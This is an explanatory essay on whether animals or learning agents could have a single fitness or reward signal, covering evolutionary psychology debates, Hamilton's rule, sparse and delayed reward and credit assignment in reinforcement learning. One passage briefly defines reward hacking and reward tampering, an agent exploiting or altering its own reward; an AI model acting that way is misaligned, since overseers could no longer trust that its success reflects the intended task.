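# Learning a General Fitness or Reward Signal from Sparse, Delayed and Noisy Feedback, and How Rewards Are Gamed

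## What would a general fitness or reward signal be?

A forager has time to gather either ripe fruit from a tree or the bitter leaves beside it, but not both. Natural selection is the process by which inherited designs that leave more surviving descendants become more common, so over many generations it favours foragers whose choices between foods have that effect. A forager cannot sense how many surviving descendants a choice will lead to, but it can sense that the fruit is sweet, the leaves are bitter and its stomach is empty. The sweetness of the fruit does not indicate whether the leaves contain a nutrient the forager badly lacks.

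A general fitness signal would close this gap. It would be a single quantity inside the agent that rose whenever the agent's actions raised its expected contribution to later generations and fell whenever they lowered it, whether those actions involved food, shelter, a mate or a sick child. An agent with such a signal would not need a separate taste for sugar or dislike of cold, but animals seem to have these separate preferences. Biologists, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all asked why, and whether some agent, living or artificial, could do without them. They use different terms, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from treating terms with different meanings as interchangeable.

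### Fitness, reward and utility

Fitness is the expected contribution of a design to later generations. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) adopts the biologist Alan Grafen's definition of fitness as the average number of offspring of animals with a given design. He is arguing against colleagues who count the children of particular people. A forager killed by lightning at fifteen leaves no children, but may still have had the best design in the valley.

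Selection depends on how well designs do relative to one another. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) expresses this as q′ = wq, where q is a design's share of the population before selection, q′ is its share afterward, and w is its relative fitness, which averages 1 over the population. Suppose half of all foragers have a design that averages 2.2 surviving offspring, the other half have one that averages 1.8, and offspring inherit their parent's design. The relative fitnesses are 1.1 and 0.9, so the two designs make up 55% and 45% of the next generation.

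Inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, because relatives are likely to carry the same inherited design features. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative's reproduction and c is the cost to the helper's own. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight first cousins, which would exactly break even because r is one half for a brother and one eighth for a first cousin.

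Reward is a different kind of thing. It is a number that a learning agent receives after acting, and the agent's learning rule uses it to change the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such agents, describes their lives as a sequence of steps: the agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

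r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is normally a little below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The agent tries to find the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest expected return.

The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards to situations or outcomes. In animals it is largely inherited. Singh, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the term "reward" misleads people from psychology, where it means an object or event, such as a piece of food. In reinforcement learning the reward is a signal, and in an animal that signal always comes from inside. When an animal tastes an apple, the reward is the number its brain generates in response, rather than the apple itself.

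Animals also learn to predict reward, and they act on the predictions. The learned predictor is called the value function, and its output can differ from the reward function's. The online essay *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Many people refuse to try it because their value function rates the plan as bad, even though their reward function would score the drug very highly if they took it.

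Utility, a term from economics, is the quantity that an agent's choices maximise, given its beliefs. If a shopper's choices are consistent enough, an economist can assign the shopper a utility function without assuming that anything in the shopper's head represents utility. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call utility maximisation a simple idealisation, useful for spotting patterns in behaviour. They object when biologists treat fitness the same way and then mistake the pattern for the mechanism that produces it. An animal might behave just as a fitness-maximiser would in every situation anyone has observed, yet contain nothing that represents fitness.

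Animals have machinery that responds to proximate cues, which are things they can sense now, such as sweetness, that have tended to go with fitness. Symons points out that selection could not have given men a detector for a woman's age, only detectors for visible features that went reliably with age over a long stretch of the past. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point with spiders. Genes can build circuitry that fires when a large spider is in view, but they have no direct way to build circuitry that fires when the animal has good reason to believe that a spider is somewhere behind it, even though a spider there is also bad for fitness.

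The last term, credit assignment, means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, gives an example that shows how hard this can be. An animal eats sugary food in autumn and stores it as fat, which keeps it alive through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. If its only reward came in summer, the animal would have to pick out those autumn meals from everything else it had done over most of a year. An inherited reward for sweetness removes most of the difficulty because it arrives within seconds of the bite.

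### The outer loop and the inner loop

That example involves two processes that run at very different speeds. The outer loop is the slow process that selects or adjusts learners. In nature this is evolution, and in a laboratory it may be a designer who keeps changing the reward function until the agents do well. The inner loop is the fast learning inside each learner. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how, across generations, selection and mutation change what animals find rewarding, while each animal learns within its lifetime how to get those rewards.

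Very little passes back from the inner loop to the outer one. In Frank's treatment, an individual inherits θ and changes it by Δθ through learning. Its success depends on θ + Δθ, but its offspring start from θ, apart from mutations. A forager who learns which trees fruit early may raise more young as a result. The young inherit the taste for fruit and the capacity to remember trees, but they have to find the trees themselves. Frank calls this nonheritable learning. In the long run, it improves the learning process, whereas a system that passed on its learned parameters would get better at the particular problem it faces.

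The two loops also give a precise sense to the idea of a good reward function. Singh and colleagues start from a fitness function, which takes the whole history of an agent's life and returns one number. They then ask which reward function, when an agent learns from it, produces the lives with the highest expected fitness:

R* = arg max over R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function R in an environment drawn from some range, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The definition doesn't require R* to resemble F. A reward for exploring, or for sweetness, qualifies if learners who have it end up with more descendants. So even for a creature shaped by selection for fitness, the claim that fitness is the best thing to reward is not true by definition, and it is quite possibly false.

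Abrantes and colleagues call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. They add that when many agents evolve together, each is part of the others' environment, so the best reward function can change and the outer loop has no fixed point to converge to. For example, the reward function that was best for a rabbit may not be the best after foxes get faster.

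### Three questions

"Could there be a general fitness signal?" runs together three questions, and people who seem to be arguing about one are often answering another.

An agent that starts without knowing what counts as fitness would have to discover from its own experience that fruit, loyalty, or a certain kind of mate leads to more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides have argued that no individual could learn this, because most of the relevant evidence arrives after the individual's death.

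Abrantes and colleagues tested in simulation whether agents could learn to act well from a fitness signal supplied from outside. They wrote a reward that tracks the survival and spread of the genes an agent carries, including copies in its relatives, and gave it to learning agents in two simple worlds. These agents became better at surviving and reproducing than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The result is encouraging but limited, because the reward came from the programmers, who could inspect every agent's genes. The paper describes it as a reward "given by God" and available only in a simulation.

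Selection may never produce such a signal, even if one is possible and would be better than the existing design, because selection works through small changes, each of which must be beneficial when it appears.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that varied human social arrangements all express one underlying rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons replied that no such rule can exist in the mind, and compared it to a chess program that consisted only of the rule "win".

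Taken literally, Symons is right that a goal does nothing without a means of pursuing it, but chess has since turned out to be an awkward example for him. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules and the results of games against itself, with no human advice about strategy. It had a learning algorithm and a search procedure, so it was not a program that consisted only of "win". Still, it could learn from just a win, loss or draw because it played millions of games and got the result promptly after each. A forager gets no comparable feedback about fitness. The comparison therefore supports Symons's view that an individual could not find out what fitness requires, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent which could observe its fitness would be unable to use the information.

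### Executing adaptations

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gives the standard account of what animals do instead: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that exists because it solved some problem affecting reproduction in the past. Selection built these mechanisms, and they combine with present circumstances to cause behaviour. If Susan salts her eggs, one should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it fitted the need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

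Behaviour therefore serves fitness only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. Symons cites a study of the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers lost food and goods as a result, and Efe men with more goods are more likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to have expected smoking to be adaptive, whereas a theorist who expects people to maximise fitness would have to explain it. He makes a similar point about family size in industrial societies, where most people have fewer children than they could raise, and know this because they have met families of modest means with many more.

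Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* brought the idea to more readers, including many people who work on AI. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream. He also notes that a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended.

Saying that an organism executes adaptations is compatible in principle with saying that it maximises expected fitness, because the first describes how its behaviour comes about and the second describes what the behaviour achieves. Similarly, a chess computer only executes instructions, yet we can sensibly say that it is trying to win. We can tell the two descriptions apart by looking at behaviour in new conditions. A decent chess program will look for a winning move even in a position that nobody has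 ever seen. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* proposes the corresponding test for taste. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Many people eat such diets and still like cheeseburgers.

So the slogan is a substantive claim, and the evidence supports it for human appetites. But it leaves open how general the mechanisms are, because a powerful, flexible learner would also be an adaptation, and an organism that used one would still be executing it. It also doesn't explain why none of the mechanisms has fitness as its goal. Tooby and Cosmides think a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

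Yudkowsky disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides, arguing in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a pure reproductive reasoner is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that eating leads to offspring, and it would give up fatty food if it learned that such food no longer helped it reproduce. It would have no reason to use contraception. But Yudkowsky supplies this reasoner at birth with a library of explicit knowledge about what has promoted reproduction. It does not learn what counts as fitness, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

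Yudkowsky gives two reasons why natural selection did not produce a general fitness signal. First, the concept of fitness is hard. Even a chimpanzee shares about 95 per cent of a person's genes, but a sister counts as one-half related because any variant in the person's genome has an even chance of being in hers. Nobody had worked this out before the twentieth century. Second, brains that learned from reward existed for many millions of years before brains that could reason about distant consequences. When reasoning arrived, applying it to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around a single goal.

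People have always understood what grandchildren are, and an overriding desire for as many as possible would have tracked fitness far better than a liking for sweet things. Most people would be pleased to have some grandchildren, but few organise their lives around maximising the number.

The single goal would also have been less clear than it sounds. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks readers whether they would accept death in exchange for a replacement, made from the same atoms, that did nothing except maximise the inclusive fitness of their genes. He expects them to find the offer abhorrent. One commenter on the essay objected that inclusive fitness is under-defined as a goal. It is unclear, for example, whether frozen copies of a genome would count, or descendants who no longer had DNA. No ancestor faced that choice, so the record of past selection fits either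 answer equally well, and a designer building a general fitness signal would have to decide whether to count them.

Even with that settled, five obstacles remain. The cues an agent can sense are unreliable guides to fitness. Learning is slow when outcomes are rare or years away. Noise obscures the outcomes, and mutation degrades the inherited reward that selection has shaped. Other agents can exploit anything a learner finds rewarding. The agent may also game its own reward, either by exploiting a flaw in what the reward measures (reward hacking) or by altering the signal (reward tampering).

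## Could an individual learn within one lifetime what promotes its fitness?

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) makes the best-known argument that no individual could learn within one lifetime what promotes its fitness. Cosmides and Tooby argue against the idea that the human mind contains only domain-general mechanisms, which treat food, mates, snakes and sisters alike and start with no information about any of them. A forager with such a mind would have to learn from experience which of her actions promoted her fitness.

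Cosmides and Tooby set a fair test. Our ancestors left descendants, so their minds must have been able to solve the problems that this required. If a purely domain-general mind would fail at even one of those problems, our ancestors did not have that kind of mind. Cosmides and Tooby give three reasons to think it would fail at many.

One reason they give is that trial-and-error learning needs a criterion of success and failure, and no single criterion correlates with fitness in every domain. Suppose a forager somehow works out that sex is necessary for having children. If he concludes that he should have sex at every opportunity, he will sometimes have it with close relatives, and inbreeding reduces fitness. If he learns this too, and generalises it to a rule of avoiding relatives, he will fail to help his kin, which is also bad for his fitness.

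Another reason is that nobody can observe the relevant statistics. The link between an action and its effect on fitness emerges over many generations, and an individual sees only a small part of one. People can be wary of snakes without ever having been bitten, and they can dislike the idea of sex with a sibling without having studied the effects of inbreeding. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments by Mineka and Cook in which rhesus monkeys reared in a laboratory showed no fear of snakes until they saw another monkey react to one with fear. When they saw another monkey react with fear to an artificial flower, they did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but they had inherited something that made this fear much easier to learn than a fear of flowers.

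The remaining reason is combinatorial explosion. An agent with a choice of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and without a built-in sense of relevance it would have to consider them all.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about observation. Taken literally, the claim about error is false, because fitness is a criterion that applies in every domain. Sex with a sister and refusing to help her are both errors because both lower inclusive fitness. The forager lacks a general criterion that he can observe, so this reason depends on the one about observation. Combinatorial explosion shows only that a learner can't try everything, and a competent learner doesn't need to. AlphaZero could examine only a tiny fraction of possible chess games, but it learned from its results which moves deserved attention. It could do this because it always found out who had won.

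### Helping a brother

Cosmides and Tooby support that claim with the case of a woman deciding how much to help her full brother. Suppose that by helping she will have C fewer children and he will have B more. Their relatedness is one half, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours her helping when C < ½B.

The answer is different for her brother's fitness, because the benefit to him counts in full and the cost to his sister counts half. He therefore gains by pressing for help until half the cost equals his benefit. Their mother is equally related to both, so she gains whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If the help would give the brother two extra children, the limits are as follows.

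| Whose fitness | Favours help when | Highest cost worth paying, in children |
|---|---|---|
| The sister's | C < ½B | 1 |
| Their mother's | C < B | 2 |
| The brother's | ½C < B | 4 |

If helping would leave the sister with one and a half fewer children, she should refuse, although her mother and brother would both gain if she agreed. If it would leave her with three fewer, her mother should want her to refuse too.

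Suppose a forager agrees to help her brother, and can expect to have one and a half fewer children as a result. She may see that his children are doing well and that her own family has had a poor year, but she cannot see how many children she would have had if she had refused. She could compare families who helped each other with families who did not, but they would also differ in health and luck, and she knows too few families for those differences to average out.

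Even if someone reliable told her that helping would leave her with one and a half fewer children (C) and her brother with two more (B), she still would not know whether to help, because she could not tell from those numbers that her brother's child should count half as much as her own. With enough evidence she could in principle learn C and B, which are ordinary facts about causes and effects. The one half comes from counting copies of inherited design features, and a learner who isn't already trying to increase those copies has no reason to arrive at it. If she gives slightly too much, nothing that happens afterward will show her the mistake.

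She can't safely rely on her family to tell her what promotes her fitness either. Selection should have shaped her mother and brother to teach her rules that serve their own fitness, and Cosmides and Tooby expect children to have evolved some resistance to such teaching.

### What natural selection can detect

Natural selection can produce the right rule even though no one in the population knows it. Suppose women inherit different degrees of willingness to help their brothers. Some stop helping when the cost exceeds a fifth of the benefit, some when it exceeds half, and some only when it exceeds the whole benefit. None of them finds out whether her limit is the best one, but the genes for stopping at half leave slightly more copies of themselves, counting those in brothers' children.

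The advantage can be tiny. Suppose a design gives people 1 per cent more children than the alternatives, which is about a fiftieth of a child per person when the average is two. Nobody could notice a difference that small, but in a population large enough for luck to average out, the design would go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in a little over 900 generations, or roughly 23,000 years.

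Cosmides and Tooby call selection omniscient because it "counts up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations. That is too generous, since selection can compare only designs that actually occur and exploit only regularities that last long enough to matter. If a spring became poisonous last year, only the individuals who live near it can find out. Cosmides and Tooby accept that learning can pick up some regularities and that some mechanisms in the mind may be domain-general, but they conclude that general mechanisms could not have produced fit behaviour without specialised procedures or information.

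### General learning with inherited rewards

So the argument counts against a learner that inherits no criterion of success, but it is much less clear that it counts against one that inherits some rewards and learns how to get them. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* that humans are the second kind of learner. They agree that humans could not have evolved as purely general-purpose problem solvers, since such a creature would have no goals and no way to tell when it had reached one. They think evolved motives solve this problem.

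Hunger is their main example. A child could do countless things at any moment, and hunger narrows them to those that might lead to food. The child might cry for its mother, copy someone who is eating, or repeat what worked yesterday. Hunger doesn't determine which of these the child tries, but the child learns from feeling full that the method worked.

Their best animal case comes from the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string for ravens to reach. Some pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. They did this soon after first meeting the problem, without much trial and error. Ravens' ancestors did not find meat on strings, so the birds can't have inherited the solution. They may have inherited each movement, and presumably inherited the liking for meat.

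The same approach can solve the sister's problem. She could inherit an affection that makes a gain to her brother feel about half as good as a gain to herself, a weighting she could never have learned. She could also inherit some cue to who her brother is. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that living together from an early age was such a cue. She could then use general learning to find out what her brother lacks and how much she would give up by spending an afternoon helping him.

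Cosmides and Tooby could accept nearly all of this. The remaining dispute is over how much an animal has to inherit, and the evidence on taste aversion suggests that it inherits more than a set of rewards. When a rat eats something and later feels sick, it connects the sickness with the food rather than with lights or sounds it met more recently, and it can do so over much longer delays than most learning allows. The rat has inherited a tendency to link nausea to its likely cause, as well as a dislike of nausea.

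The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that animals can inherit far less than Cosmides and Tooby suppose. They had written that a woman who chose a mate using her taste preferences for food would choose a very strange one. Buller replies that this confuses the behaviour that solves a problem with the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Suppose a girl learns by imitation. She copies her parents in choosing plump, juicy peaches, and later copies how other women choose their mates. The same general mechanism would give her different standards for food and for mates.

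This is a good answer to the claim that every problem needs its own mechanism, but it does not explain where the standards come from. If everyone in the valley chooses peaches by copying someone else, copying can't be the reason their standard correlates with fitness. Copying is also a poor guide to how much to help a brother, because the easiest people to copy are the mother and the brother, whose fitness interests differ from the learner's.

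Buller offers imitation only as an illustration. He thinks the main human adaptation is the brain's plasticity, helped by a small number of inherited learning biases. For example, infants prefer to look at three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they do not prefer a real face to the blobs. Experience gradually turns this crude bias into skilled face recognition. If much of the mind develops this way, selection had to specify far less than the "hundreds or thousands" of inherited modules that some evolutionary psychologists propose. But a preference for blobs guides an infant's attention, while the sister lacks guidance about what to want. The case that people inherit little is therefore stronger for knowledge than for motives.

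Some of this disagreement comes from the word "domain". In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson find at least five meanings of the word in one published definition. They propose that a domain is an adaptive problem, or a set of suitably related ones, and they distinguish mechanisms from the information they use. Arguments against an empty mind don't rule out a general-purpose mechanism, because such a mechanism can work on information about one particular domain.

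Wheeler and Atkinson's example is Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Shakey planned with a system based on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problems, and it had built-in knowledge of its small world. It was very slow, but it moved the blocks, so combinatorial explosion did not stop it from acting. Wheeler and Atkinson still expect natural selection to have favoured specialised mechanisms, because later robots with specialised layers of control were faster and could cope with ordinary, changing surroundings. But a comparison of a few simple machines, most of them built in the last century, is weak evidence about how well general learning can work.

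Wheeler and Atkinson also raise a problem for their own definition. A crab's shell protects it against predators that cut and predators that crush. The shell is a general-purpose solution if these count as two problems, but a specialised one if being attacked counts as a single problem. They find no way to choose between the two descriptions. Pain is ambiguous in the same way, since it is general compared with a fear of snakes and specific compared with a signal of fitness. It is therefore more useful to ask how many kinds of situation one inherited reward can cover before it stops correlating with fitness than to ask whether it is domain-general.

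### Is there one stable thing to learn?

Kaj Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* challenges our assumption so far that fitness is a single thing an individual could learn about if the evidence arrived in time. When factory soot blackened parts of England, dark peppered moths became better camouflaged than light ones and spread. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. Sotala says that selection favoured particular colours at particular times, and that fitness is our measure of how strongly it favoured them.

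Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. All 36 moths with two light copies get to breed, along with three quarters of the 48 mixed moths and half of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. Fitness here is the number of copies passed on per original copy, which is 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder never thought about fitness, which Sotala calculates afterwards from the results.

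In another of his cases, the target keeps reversing. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. When such bacteria are rare, they do well by killing their competitors. Once they have taken over, everyone nearby is immune, and a strain that saves energy by making only the antidote does better. When the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. Once the antidote is also gone, making the toxin is an advantage again.

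Sotala is right that no trait is a permanent target, but fitness itself can still be one. "Contribute more to later generations than your rivals do" means the same thing in clean air as in soot, and with or without the toxin. The best way to achieve it can change with the weather and with what everyone else is doing, just as the best opening in chess depends on the opponent even though the goal is always checkmate.

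That is a problem for an individual learner, who has to infer the definition from the recommendations. Another of his examples, taken from a textbook, shows how misleading they can be. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose a bush among bushes has 10 surviving seedlings, a tree among bushes has 14, a bush among trees has 4 and a tree among trees has 7. Growing a trunk is the better choice whatever the neighbours do, so trees take over, and the average number of surviving seedlings falls from 10 to 7. A plant that judged its choices by whether its results were improving would conclude that growing a trunk had been a mistake.

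Even a stable goal might not fit into a single reward signal. The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Abel and colleagues (2024) list it among the *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's preferences fit this description only if they satisfy five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025, revised 2026) argues that living things violate at least two of these axioms.

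The completeness axiom requires that any two outcomes can be compared. Hamidi and Deacon point out that evolution fills different niches with organisms that no common scale can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems to be the weaker half of their case, because a reward signal would have to rank only the options open to one organism. A grasshopper cannot become grass, and the options it does have may still be comparable.

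The independence axiom says that if you prefer one plan to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third plan in the same proportion. Hamidi and Deacon argue that bodily needs can break this rule because they act as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. For example, an animal might want as much food as it can get while keeping its average risk of death to 4 per cent. Open ground offers 10 units of food at a risk of 8 per cent, and a thicket offers 4 units at 3 per cent. Open ground exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers the thicket. But if it spends half its time in a safe burrow with no food, spending the other half on open ground gives 5 units at an allowed risk of 4 per cent, while the thicket gives only 2 units. The animal now prefers open ground, and maximising the average of a single reward could not produce this reversal.

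The mathematics is correct for an animal with a fixed limit on risk, but fitness contains no such limit. If each unit of food adds a tenth of an offspring and death removes two, open ground is worth 0.84 offspring and the thicket 0.34. Open ground is still worth more if both values are halved. Fitness, as an expected contribution to later generations, is already a single number that combines food and danger at some exchange rate. An animal that sets a fixed limit on danger may be using a good rule of thumb because it has no way to learn that rate.

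Hamidi and Deacon also discuss theories on which a kind of natural selection takes place inside the brain, with patterns of neural activity copying themselves, varying and competing. Such a process still wouldn't let an individual detect the effects on fitness that natural selection can. In the model they describe, patterns spread according to how well they solve a task, so something must already determine what counts as solving it. Hamidi and Deacon trace an animal's rewards back to bodily set points, such as a normal temperature, and then to the evolution that set them.

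### People who know the theory

Cosmides and Tooby allow that divine beings and evolutionary biologists, as well as natural selection, can assess the fitness consequences of actions. The biologists are an important exception because each has only one lifetime. They can know about Hamilton's rule and the costs of inbreeding because science pools evidence from many lives. Anyone can now look up the figure of one half that the sister could never have discovered, and a person who wanted to maximise inclusive fitness could make a reasonable start by thinking about how to do it.

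Hardly anyone tries to maximize their fitness. Some sperm donors have had hundreds of children with very little effort or expense, yet most men who know this have never considered donating. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes how some writers on AI conclude from such facts that a process that selects for one thing can produce an intelligence that aims at another.

Others think that people have done well enough by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased our fitness, and that we find no ruins left by earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. The growth of the human population shows that our inherited motives worked well for a long time, but not that they track fitness now. We also can't infer much from a large population about which designs within it are doing best,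 since relative fitness averages 1 in a population of any size.

Sotala thinks that people have always weighed children against other things they want, and that even small modern families fit this pattern. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset, and people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. This is a plausible description of people's motives, but on this account none of those motives is a desire for fitness.

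Knowledge can change how people pursue what they want. A couple who want a child can use fertility medicine, and a woman who worries about her brother can find out what would help him most. But learning that her brother's child counts half as much as her own toward her inclusive fitness gives her no reason to care about inclusive fitness. If she helps her brother, it will probably be because she was already fond of him.

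## How much do rare, late and noisy rewards slow learning?

A forager with an inherited reward doesn't have to discover what matters, but she still has to learn how to get it. This takes longer if the reward comes rarely, arrives long after the action that earned it, or is sometimes wrong. We can estimate how much extra experience each difficulty requires. The amounts differ enormously, and even a lot of random error adds relatively little.

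### Too few children to count

Suppose a forager can live on either of two foods. People who live on one have 2.1 surviving children on average, and people who live on the other have 2.0. The variance in family size is, say, 2. How many lives would it take to find out which food is better?

Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two groups:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of observations each group needs, σ² is the variance and d is the true difference. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the foods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With these foods, n is about 3,100 lives, and the forager has only one.

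If the foods also differ by half a standard deviation in how she feels an hour after eating, the same formula gives 63 meals of each, which she could eat in a couple of months.

She has to eat something, so she can choose whichever food has done better so far, even if the evidence wouldn't satisfy a statistician. This works much less well when she judges the foods by how many children she has than by how she feels after meals. If she could live one life on each food and compare the number of children, she would pick the better food about 52 per cent of the time. If she ate ten meals of each and went by the feeling in her body, she would pick it about 87 per cent of the time.

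That assumes the food that feels better is also the one that leads to more children, which only natural selection can establish.

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson argues that individuals who judged each choice by how many offspring it produced would sometimes choose wrongly, because they have too few offspring to learn from. An inherited utility function lets an individual benefit from the experience of many others.

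In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) uses a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown odds and must decide how long to keep trying both. Each pull yields some rate of consumption, and each rate of consumption brings offspring at a particular average rate. Robson shows that although the odds may be entirely new to the species, an individual can still do as well as possible if it inherits a utility function that maps consumption to expected offspring and follows a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities. He also proves that any rule that did this well for all possible odds would produce choices that fit the same utility function, whether or not the animal's brain represented it.

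The model assumes that the individual gets a great many pulls and that selection has already found the right function. It therefore shows only how quickly an animal can learn to get what it already values.

Real animals are good at this kind of learning. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two options that paid off with different, unknown probabilities. The birds gave up some immediate payoff to find out more about the options, and they came within 5 per cent of the highest payoff any strategy could have achieved. He also cites a theoretical result that a foraging animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there drops to the best average rate it could get overall. The animal doesn't know that rate at first, but it can learn it by using a simple rule of thumb.

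People can also learn from noisy payoffs before they understand them. In another experiment that Robson cites, subjects drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but occasionally brought very large losses, so they lost money on average. The other two paid less but made money on average. Healthy subjects began to favour the better decks before they could explain why, and changes in their skin conductance suggested an unconscious bias against the bad ones. Subjects with damage to one part of the frontal lobes lacked this skin response and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why they were worse.

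### Rare success

Some rewards come only after a series of correct actions. Suppose an agent has two options at each of 20 steps and gets a reward only if all 20 choices are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. Before its first success, every episode scores zero, so the agent can't tell an attempt with 19 correct choices from one with none.

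With one extra reward halfway through, the agent would need only about 1,000 episodes to find the first ten actions and about 1,000 more to find the rest. With a reward every five steps, it would need about 130 in all.

We can also measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one sequence from a million takes 20 bits. A reward that is nearly always zero supplies very little information, because the agent could have predicted the zero. In this example it supplies about 0.00002 bits per episode, so collecting 20 bits takes about a million episodes.

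Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a version of this problem. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to a maths problem, a checking program (the verifier) scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail on all the answers in a group of eight about 92 per cent of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, reports that groups with identical scores are common even when the verifier is correct.

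Such training works anyway because language models don't start by choosing at random. A model that already makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps will get all 20 right about once in eight attempts. In that case, training only has to make an existing ability more reliable.

Another remedy is to give the learner more than one number per attempt. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". A score out of five contains at most 2.3 bits, and the baker can't tell from it that the cake needed more cherries.

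The post describes Feedback Descent, a method in which an evaluator comments on the best attempts so far and a language model uses the comments to revise them. One test was to design molecules that bind to a target protein. Besides a score, the evaluator might report that a molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would have helped it bind. The method needed on average 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning system for molecular design. Some of this advantage probably comes from the language model's existing knowledge of chemistry, which it needs to turn a comment about a missing amine into a better molecule.

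### Late rewards

A reward can also arrive reliably but late, after the agent has taken many other actions. Learning algorithms have two main ways to work out which actions led to the reward.

A whole-episode learner, also called a Monte Carlo learner, waits until each episode ends, records the total reward, and averages the totals for each action across the episodes in which it took that action. Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction toward the prediction one step later. Suppose a forager sets out for a distant valley and sees from a ridge that the trees there are full of fruit. She then predicts more food for the day, and can raise her estimate of the decision to set out before she has eaten anything.

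*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) mathematically analyses the bias of temporal-difference estimates. These estimates are biased, meaning wrong on average, because they depend on later estimates that may also be wrong. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, a reward of 100 comes at the end, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the immediate reward plus the next action's estimate. After one episode, the estimate for the last action is 10 and all the others are still zero. After the second episode, the action before it gets an estimate of 1, and after the third, the one before that gets 0.1. An action ten steps before the last gets only a billionth of a point when credit first reaches it.

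Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay. But their theorem is about the first update, and later updates are larger. If the agent took the same path every time, the estimate ten steps back would reach half its true value after about 110 episodes. They mean the exponential claim to apply to agents whose paths vary because of chance or exploration, as an animal's usually do.

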